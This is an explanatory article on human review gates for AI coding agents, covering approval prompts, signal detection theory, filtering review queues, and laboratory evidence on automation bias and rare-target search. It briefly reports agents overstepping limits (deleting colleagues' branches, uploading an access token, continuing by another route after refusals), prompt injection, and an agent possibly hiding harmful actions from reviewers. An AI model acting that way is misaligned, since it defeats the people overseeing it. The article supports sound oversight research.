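# Human review gates and the detection of individual harmful actions

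## What a review gate is and what it can change

A review gate is a step at which a person must approve something before it takes effect. Hospitals, software teams and public agencies have long used such steps, and companies that build AI agents have adopted them to keep people in charge of what the agents do. The most common form is the approval prompt. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old-looking names, and prepares a command to delete every match. Before the command runs, the tool shows it to the programmer and waits for a yes or no.

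The request and the deletion come from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts them from the company's internal incident log. The programmer may have meant only the local branches. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person reading one line of text is the last check before the agent acts on that misunderstanding and deletes the colleagues' work.

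*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The paper excludes programs that only complete code as a person types. The language model inside an agent produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a file reader, a command line or a web browser) and the details to run it with. Ordinary software then reads the request and carries it out. An approval prompt appears between the request and its execution.

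Most tool calls never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one set of rules forbids dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it can read and edit files and run commands inside a version-controlled working folder, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

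The remainder can also go to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 production systems as of April 2026, and wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That claim fits current practice less well, because in August Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several plans would start with an automated reviewer in place of routine prompts. A person still decides in manual mode, and in auto mode when the automated reviewer has blocked too many actions in a session.

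### Forms of gate, and what the reviewer sees

Requiring approval for each action gives the reviewer the most decisions and often the least information about each one. Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts in production systems by the information each prompt displays. Some only ask a question such as "Allow this action?". Others add an explanation of the risk or a diff, a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after the change. Most show the raw command on a single line, and Wang and colleagues identify these as the prompts with the shallowest information.

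Even a reader who understands the command may not know its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In the branch case, the line would show a pattern or a list of names, but not whose unfinished work is on those branches.

Tools also differ in the responses they offer the reviewer. Some accept only yes or no, some let the reviewer edit the command or attach a comment, and many offer "always allow", which approves both the current action and later ones that nobody has read yet.

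A plan gate comes earlier than an action gate and covers more at once. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan. In most sessions, the agent cannot edit the source until the person accepts the plan. The person can send the plan back, accept it and review each edit, or accept it and leave the rest to auto mode. If they choose auto mode, approving the plan largely replaces approving individual actions.

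Here the reviewer sees a prose statement of intentions, which can expose a misunderstanding about the goal before anything has happened. For example, "delete stale branches on the server" would alert a programmer who meant the local ones. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan has no way to catch an error in the arguments of a low-level command. Even when the plan is sensible, the pattern used to select branches may match forty too many.

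With live monitoring and a stop button, work continues unless somebody interrupts it. This is not strictly a gate, since nothing waits for approval, but people use it for the same purpose and it competes with gates for the same human attention. The supervisor watches a log of the agent's actions, sometimes with a running account of its reasoning, which Dhanorkar and colleagues warn can differ from what the agent does. The supervisor can also only stop an action after it has begun, so halting the branch deletion halfway saves only half the branches.

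Review of finished work is the form most familiar to programmers, who already read one another's changes before merging them into a shared codebase. The reviewer has the complete result, usually as a diff with test results, and more time than a prompt allows. This review is a true gate for the code itself, because the code has no effect until somebody merges it. But it comes too late to stop the actions the agent took along the way, and it may not reveal them either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, whose effects may never appear in the code. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a reviewer could read every line of the resulting code without finding any sign of it.

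### Noticing a harm and blocking it

A reviewer can recognize that an action is dangerous and still approve it, or reject it for some other reason without noticing the danger. Studies that measure only detection or only rejection can therefore mislead.

A reviewer can notice that an action is dangerous and still approve it. For example, a programmer might see that a command deletes branches from the shared server, remember asking for a clean-up, and conclude that this must be it. Automated reviewers fail in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own classifier, the model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. This error is easy to make with overreach, meaning an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for, because the command is usually an ordinary one. In an example from Wang and colleagues,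 whether the agent may delete every temporary file in a folder depends on the project and on what its owner wants, which a reviewer can't tell from the command alone.

A reviewer can also block a harmful command without recognising the harm. Reviewers refuse commands because the syntax is unfamiliar, because they would rather do the job another way, or because they are busy and refusing feels safer. The refusal stops the harm, at least for the moment, but the reviewer may well approve the same action later in a more familiar form.

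Blocking an action does not always stop the agent from pursuing it another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests and watched the agent carry on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit that the refusals were meant to set. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues made a related complaint that correcting the agent's mistakes during a run did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

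In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent on tasks with planted defects. The experiment measured separately how careful and successful participants believed they were, what they visibly did to check the work, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. Only the last measure indicates whether a harm got through, because someone can feel thorough, open every file and still leave the defect in place.

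### The four outcomes of a review

Each action that reaches a reviewer is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either blocks or approves it. The table shows these four outcomes for an invented case in which a reviewer receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action (20)** | Caught: 5 | Missed: 15 |
| **Harmless action (980)** | Blocked by mistake: 25 | Rightly approved: 955 |

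Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, here 2%. The catch rate is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. Some sources report its complement, the false-negative rate, which here is 75%. The false-block rate is the share of reviewed harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, here 25 out of 980, or about 2.6%. In signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out a signal from noise, the catch rate is called the hit rate and the false-block rate is called the false-alarm rate.

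A catch rate means little without the false-block rate, because a reviewer who refuses every request catches every harm but lets no work get done. The overall approval rate is the easiest figure for a company to collect, but it is even less informative. The reviewer in the table misses three-quarters of the harmful requests and approves 97% of all 1,000 requests, while a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Anthropic also reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code and took it as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

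Reviewers miss harms for several reasons, including automation bias and approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, as when the programmer accepts the agent's statement that the branches are out of date. This can happen at the very first prompt. Approval fatigue develops as prompts accumulate and people pay less attention to each one, until they approve without reading. An observer who sees only the approval can't distinguish either problem from a real judgement that the command is fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than from increased trust.

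Reviewers can also miss a harmful action because they aren't shown enough to recognise it. Even an alert and sceptical reviewer who sees only "python3 setup.py" cannot tell whether the script is harmful, and rest or training won't change that. Blaming every miss on inattention would be unfair to the reviewer and would lead the designer to the wrong fix.

### Three ways to reduce harm

When an organisation adds a gate and harm goes down, any of three things may have happened.

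The occurrence rate is how often agents attempt harmful actions. A planning step can lower it before anyone reviews or refuses an action. For example, if the programmer and the agent agree that "old branches" means only the local ones, the agent never prepares the command that would have deleted the others. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put effort into joint planning largely so that they would have less to review and repair afterwards.

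The catch rate may have risen, for example if the prompt listed each branch's owner and the date of its last change. A programmer who would otherwise have approved the deletion might then have refused after seeing that a branch belonged to a colleague and had been changed the day before.

A review gate may also reduce the damage from harmful actions that get through. A supervisor who stops a run after the third deletion limits the loss, and so does a gate that divides one large action into several small ones. Much of this protection comes from tools that are not gates. Version control lets a team restore what an agent deleted. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and networks a program can access, whether or not anyone is paying attention. OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate layers, with the sandbox determining what Codex can technically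 do and the policy determining when it must ask for approval. Because products ship these layers together, someone comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one can easily credit the reviewer with protection that came from the sandbox.

The central question about review gates is whether they help people catch the particular harmful action in front of them or mainly make harmful actions rarer. A fall in total harm doesn't settle this, because the total depends on how many harmful actions reach the reviewer, what share of them the reviewer misses, and how much damage each miss does. The reviewer in the table caught one in four of 20 harmful requests and let 15 through. If a planning step cuts the harmful requests to 8 and the reviewer still catches one in four, 6 get through. Harm falls by 60%, although the reviewer is no better at recognising it. Even if the reviewer became worse and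 caught only one of the 8, harm would still fall by more than half.

An organisation that only wants fewer accidents might not care whether a review gate achieves this through better planning or by catching individual harmful actions. The difference matters when a harmful action has a cause that the gate does not make rarer. For example, an agent that reads a web page can pick up instructions that an attacker has hidden there, a technique known as prompt injection. If this happens after a person has approved a sound plan, the plan offers no protection, and the remaining defences are the sandbox and the reviewer's ability to recognise one bad command among many good ones. If good planning kept accidents low, the accident record does not measure that ability.

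Measuring detection requires knowing which actions were harmful, including the ones the reviewer let pass. Ordinary records are a poor source for this because a miss may leave no trace until much later. Researchers therefore use seeded tests, in which they place a known harmful item among real ones and see whether the reviewer stops it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly calls for evaluating detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it took, and how well the system recovered. The presence of an approval button doesn't show how well a product does on any of these measures.

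## How a gate can reduce harm without catching more of it

Setting aside how much damage each action does, the harm that gets past a gate is a simple product:

harmful actions executed = harmful actions attempted × (1 − catch rate)

For any gate, the number of harmful actions that get through equals the number attempted times the share that reviewers miss, if actions that bypass the reviewer count as misses. Suppose an agent without a gate would attempt 100 harmful actions in a year. One company adds a gate with a planning step that halves the attempts to 50, and its reviewers catch 14% of those, close to the rate paid testers achieved in a test that Anthropic published in August. That leaves 50 × 0.86 = 43 harmful actions. Another company's gate doesn't change what the agent attempts, but its reviewers catch 57%, which leaves 100 × 0.43 = 43.

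The two companies have identical accident records, but they are not equally safe once a particular harmful action has arisen. If the command that deletes colleagues' branches reaches a reviewer, it gets through 86 times in 100 at the company with the planning step and 43 times in 100 at the other. Planning has no further effect once the command exists. If prompt injection produced 20 extra harmful attempts at each company, about 17 would succeed at the company with the planning step, where reviewers catch 14%, and about 9 at the other, where reviewers catch 57%.

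However, by reducing the number of harmful attempts, a planning step also prevents harm in the many tool calls that no person sees, where a better reviewer would not help.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and how readily they block. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong.

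In this theory, each action gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Harmful actions give more on average, but some harmless actions look worse than some harmful ones. The reviewer sets a decision threshold and blocks everything above it. The standard version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for harmless actions, and another of the same width, centred further up the scale, for harmful ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about 68% of any normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre.

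Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the catch rate H and the false-block rate F are enough to work out the distance. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are then

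d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where c is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two centres. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative value means a lean towards blocking.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses an invented memory test to show why the ability to tell old faces from new ones should be measured separately from the readiness to say yes. One participant recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, which gives a d′ of 2.0. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their memories are about equally good, since z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.5) is 0, giving the second participant a d′ of about 2.05. The second participant averages only 74% correct, against 84% for the first, because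 they say yes more readily.

The reviewer who caught 5 of 20 harmful requests and wrongly blocked 25 of 980 harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.3, a moderate ability to tell the two apart, and a c of about 1.3, a strong lean towards approval. With a neutral threshold, the same reviewer would catch about 74% of the harmful requests but also block more than 250 of the harmless ones.

A reviewer's d′ depends on the surroundings as well as the reviewer. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, distinguish confusion that comes from the observer, such as from poor training, from confusion that comes from the surroundings, such as from a weak signal. Even an expert asked to approve "python3 setup.py" has a d′ near zero unless the prompt displays the script it runs.

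### The threshold that costs least

A reviewer can't avoid errors when the two curves overlap, but can choose which errors to make. Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write out the expected value of any threshold from the base rate, the payoffs and the chance of each outcome. If one counts only the cost of errors, the average cost per reviewed action is

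p × M × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × B × F

Now consider all the actions that would give the reviewer one particular amount of suspicion. Approving them costs M for each harmful one, and blocking them costs B for each harmless one. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × M × (chance of this evidence if harmful) > (1 − p) × B × (chance of this evidence if harmless)

Dividing one chance by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up with harmful actions than with harmless ones. The rule becomes: block when

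likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (B / M)

Lynn and Barrett credit this result to a paper that Tanner and Swets published in 1954, and an appendix from the US National Academies uses the same balance to choose the cut-off for a medical test. For two bell curves of equal width, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is 999/100, or about 10, so a reviewer should block only on evidence that is at least ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The best c is then 1.53, and the reviewer catches about 22% of harmful actions. If 1 action in 100 is harmful, the right-hand side is 99/100, the best c is almost zero, and the reviewer catches about 78% with the same sensitivity.

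The reviewer is applying the same standard both times. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, blocking is the better choice once the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. When 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the chance starts at 0.1%, so the evidence has to raise it tenfold. When 1 in 100 is harmful, it starts at about 1%, so anything slightly suspicious is enough to justify a block.

A reviewer who lets 78% of harmful actions through may be making the best use of poor evidence, so a low catch rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

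A reviewer who aims to be right as often as possible needs a very different threshold. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives it as the one above with both errors treated as equally bad. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, c is 4.6, and the reviewer is right 99.9% of the time but catches only about 6 of every 100,000 harmful actions. This is a danger for review gates because Lynn and Barrett report that people adapt more easily to how common a target is than to how bad each error is. A programmer who has learned from experience that prompts are nearly always harmless, but hasn't taken in how bad the exception would be, will drift towards approving everything.

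### Filtering the queue

An organisation can raise the prevalence of harmful actions among those reviewed without changing the agent or the reviewer. If 1 of 1,000 actions is harmful and a filter lets 900 of the harmless ones run without review, the reviewer receives 99 harmless actions and 1 harmful one. Prevalence rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the best catch rate rises from 22% to 78%.

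The table compares this with still sending every action to the reviewer but using better prompts to double the sensitivity. A miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false block throughout.

| | Harmful share of queue | d′ | Best c | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 900 harmless actions filtered out | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | −0.01 | 78% | 23% |
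| No filter, better prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% |

The filter and the better prompts have similar catch rates but different false-block rates. Better prompts help the reviewer recognise more of the harmful actions. The filter only makes the reviewer readier to refuse, including about 23 of the 99 harmless actions that remain.

The filter is still worth having. If a false block counts as 1 and a miss as 100, approving all 1,000 actions gives an average total of 100. The reviewer without a filter lowers this only to about 90, which hardly justifies the interruptions. With the filter, the total is about 45. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something close to this on practical grounds. It holds that people cannot approve every action in long chains of agent work, and that developers and deployers should choose where humans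 intervene based on an action's risk and reversibility.

These figures assume that the two bell curves have equal widths, that the reviewer knows the prevalence, and that the filter never lets a harmful action past. If it let through one harmful action in ten, the overall catch rate would be a little under 70%. The weakest assumption is probably that the harmless actions left in the queue are no harder to judge than the ones removed. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic lets file reads, text searches and code navigation run before its automated reviewer sees anything. A person would have approved most of these at a glance. The harmless actions that remain look more like the harmful ones, so d′ may well be lower for the shorter queue than for the longer one.

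People also move their thresholds less than the theory recommends. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone paid four times as much as recognising a low one. The best c was −0.4, but healthy participants averaged −0.13, much nearer to neutral. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of five conditions and found that thresholds shifted in every condition, but by less than they should have. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, observers who had to follow a changing prevalence also kept their thresholds too close to neutral. This bias was stronger when they chose between two answers, as at an approval prompt, than when they set the threshold themselves.

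For a review gate, this reduces the benefit of filtering. Without the filter, a reviewer who moved only half as far from neutral as the theory recommends would already catch about 49% of harmful actions, with about 65 false blocks per 1,000 actions. The filter would then raise the catch rate to 78%.

The same reasoning applies to planning steps. Halving the attempts also halves the prevalence, so the two factors in the accounting identity are not independent. Suppose 10,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 catches 78% of them. About 22 get through. If a planning step cuts the harmful actions to 50, a reviewer who knows this and adjusts to it will catch only about 61%, and about 19 will get through. Executed harm falls by roughly a seventh instead of a half. Most of the benefit is in fewer false blocks, which drop from about 2,260 to about 1,130. Real reviewers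 may not adjust this way, but a company that makes its agent safer shouldn't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share.

### Adding a second reviewer

One remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to add a second and block whatever either rejects. Suppose each catches 57% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss about 18% of the actions (0.43 × 0.43), so together they catch 82%. If they miss exactly the same actions, together they catch 57%, and the second reviewer adds nothing except, perhaps, more false blocks. In general, the share of harmful actions that gets through is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the actions the first missed*. The second reviewer's overall catch rate, which a vendor is likely to advertise, can be a poor guide to its miss rate on those actions.

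Reviewers who work from the same information tend to miss the same things. Suppose 30% of harmful actions are indistinguishable from ordinary ones in the prompt, because the damage is inside a script that the prompt doesn't display. Two reviewers who each catch 57% overall, and whose errors on the remaining actions are unrelated, together catch about 68%. A third raises this to just under 70%, and adding more cannot raise it above 70%. A reviewer with different information, such as one who opens the script, can catch some of the actions that the others cannot recognise.

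Combining a person with an automated reviewer might help for the same reason, if they fail on different actions. In Anthropic's August test, both reviewed the same dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 800 that a person had approved.

### Deterrence by inspection

Inspection can also reduce harmful attempts when the party under review expects it. A contractor could gain G by slipping something improper into a piece of work, but would lose L if caught. If k is the chance of being caught, the attempt is worth making only when (1 − k) × G is more than k × L, which means k must be less than G / (G + L).

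If a contractor would lose nine times as much by being caught as it stands to gain, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter improper work. A reviewer who catches only 14% of such work would therefore deter all of it, but would stop very little if the contractor attempted it anyway. The organisation needn't inspect everything, but inspecting a random half of the work would cut the chance of being caught to 7%, which is too low to deter the contractor.

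Deterrence requires a party that knows about the inspection, has a choice, and has something to lose, so it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The agent that prepared to delete the shared branches had misread the request, and expecting a reviewer would not have corrected the misreading. Even if an agent did take inspection into account, a drop in logged harmful attempts would be ambiguous, because the agent might be hiding harmful actions better. Fewer attempts would then look harmful, and the reviewer would detect a smaller share of the remaining harmful ones.

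### What theory cannot settle

The d′ value of 1.5 is an illustration. The true figure for a programmer reading shell commands has to come from experiments, and it will differ between prompts, tasks and people. An experimenter also needs to record false blocks, which is harder than it sounds. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss this problem in research on vigilance, where people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them as time passes. Observers may have become less able to see the target, or they may now require stronger evidence before responding. Lower sensitivity would bring more false alarms, and a stricter threshold would bring fewer. But if observers give almost no false alarms to begin with, the number can hardly fall, and the experimenter can't tell the two explanations apart.

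Approval prompts probably have this problem. In the table above, the reviewer without a filter blocks 1.1% of harmless actions. In a test with 50 harmless prompts, that reviewer would more likely than not block none of them.

In the formulas, d′ also stays fixed however many prompts the reviewer has already read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what could happen if it doesn't. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. A language model and a set of fixed rules scored each action for risk, and actions scoring above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then lost two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches 20% at the 65th review.

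Under these rules, sending only some actions to the reviewer was safer than sending all of them. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions succeeded when 64% of all actions went to review. At that share, 42% of the dangerous actions succeeded, compared with 57% when every action went to review. With a capacity of 50, the safest share was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions succeeded, compared with 39% under full review.

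Turan states that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from human data. Two-thirds of the actions in the set are also dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if reviewers' attention falls steeply enough as their load grows, but it doesn't test whether attention does fall that steeply.

Filtering could therefore help in two ways. It raises the share of harmful actions in the queue, which justifies a lower threshold even for a reviewer who never tires, and it shortens the queue, which matters only if reviewers tire. Comparing a filtered queue with an unfiltered one wouldn't show which of these caused an improvement. An experiment would have to vary the share of harmful actions and the number of prompts separately, holding one constant while changing the other.

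## Laboratory evidence on automation bias and rare errors

A programmer reviewing an AI agent's commands at an approval prompt is checking a machine that is usually right and looking for something that is usually absent. Psychologists were studying both tasks long before such prompts existed, but in mostly separate bodies of research. Automation-bias experiments vary the advice a person receives, while search experiments vary how often the target appears.

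### Omission and commission errors

An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, a programmer who relies on a coding tool to warn about risky commands overlooks one that came without a warning. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. An example is approving the deletion of colleagues' branches because the agent called them out of date.

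*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. In all, 100 events required a response.

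Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on how to respond. It failed to announce six events, and for six others its instructions contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

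In the published study, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly than they lost on the 12 that it didn't. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the study as a warning about modern cockpit design.

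Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and some also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

Neither the "Verify" label nor telling students that they must check made a difference to either kind of error. Explaining the errors to students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce omissions. Pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events, so a pair would miss only about 10% if each member missed that share independently. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they couldn't watch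 the gauges all the time, but most second reviewers in real work have other tasks too.

### The attentional account

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. People with several things to do look less often at whatever seems to need the least attention, such as the gauges that a reliable aid monitors. Each stretch without trouble appears to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so they check even less. When the aid does fail, they may not be looking at the gauges, or they may look straight at one that contradicts the aid and not take it in.

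Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not reliably remove it. Skitka's second experiment fits that conclusion fairly well, since a direct instruction to check had no effect, and explaining the bias reduced only one kind of error and did not eliminate it.

Her first experiment fits less neatly. If students with the aid were giving less attention to the gauges, some of that attention should have gone to the joystick task, but they followed the target no better than the others and reported just as much effort. Perhaps they did not put the spare attention to use. However, students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

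On this account, a programmer who starts an agent in order to work on something else is likely to stop checking its approval prompts carefully, and will stop sooner if the agent has a good record.

### Searching for rare targets

People also miss rare targets when they work without automated advice. The best-known demonstration is a simulated baggage search that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate in that study rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

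At Wolfe's miss rates, a searcher checking 1,000 bags would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the bags contained one, and 3 of 10 if 1% did. Far fewer dangerous items would get through in the second case, but each one would be about four times as likely to be missed.

Either lower sensitivity or a stricter threshold could raise the miss rate. For a searcher with a sensitivity (d′) of 3, a stricter threshold alone could lower the catch rate from 93% to 70% and the false alarm rate from about 6% to under 1%.

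In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of displays had a target with one in which 1–30% did. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale. Thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero.

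The size of the threshold shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, targets appeared in 2–5% of displays. Very few conditions went below 1%, and the rate of harmful agent actions may well be that low.

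The threshold moved almost one standard deviation more in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right than in experiments without feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this happens because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that a "no" was correct. In one study they describe, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter as the cells became rarer when they received feedback, but neither shifted reliably without it.

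An approval prompt probably gives something closer to constant feedback than to none. When a programmer approves a command and it runs without any apparent harm, the approval seems correct. A harmful command may show no ill effect for weeks, so some mistaken approvals will seem correct too.

### Attempts to make people find rare targets

Many of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at didn't make the search more thorough. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Recording them on video improved detection generally but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Results on having two people search are mixed.

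One remedy from that list bears on yes-or-no approval prompts. When experimenters asked which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Airport screeners couldn't use this method alone, because every bag would yield a suspect item. Another team therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned. People could find the most suspicious item, but they made errors when deciding whether it was suspicious enough to count as a target.

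Becker and colleagues had more success by making targets seem less rare. They asked 102 undergraduates to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. In one version they scattered 50 extra displays through the task, each containing a T, which they circled on the screen after the student answered. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Becker and colleagues took this as evidence of better sensitivity, although a rate that low leaves little room to detect a change in how readily students reported a T. An earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

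When Becker and colleagues asked people to search for both T and O, the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested a reason. People looked sooner at shapes like the letter they had been seeing, but they didn't look at more items than before. Inserting dangerous deletions into a programmer's queue might therefore help them catch deletions but do little to help them catch a command that uploads an access token. Inserted targets may also be no better than an ordinary second check. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

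*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also reduced the effect. Changing what people expect or stand to gain has generally worked better than making them slow down. This is a difficulty for designers of approval prompts, because a reward for catching a rare harm is much harder to build than a confirmation delay.

### Rarity and time on watch

The low-prevalence effect is easy to confuse with vigilance decline, the loss of detection over time, but it can occur even when a person is not tired. Vigilance experiments compare the start of a session with the end, while prevalence experiments compare sessions where targets are common with sessions where they are rare.

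The tasks differ too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, which observers miss if they aren't looking, whereas a radiologist examines an image that stays on the screen until they move on. Screening mammograms contain only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so radiologists have to find rare targets, but the targets remain visible while they search.

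An approval prompt, like a mammogram, stays on screen until the reviewer decides, so a reviewer who misses the danger had as long as they wanted to find it. Live monitoring of an agent's log is closer to the classic vigilance task because the harmful line scrolls past, so findings on vigilance apply more directly to monitoring than to prompts. Approval fatigue is a separate effect that builds with the number of prompts rather than the hours worked.

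### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for suspicion of cancer while looking at ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when the displayed rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps reflect both the help from correct ratings and the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists never rated the images without seeing a rating, so we can't tell from these figures how many correct judgements the wrong ratings overturned.

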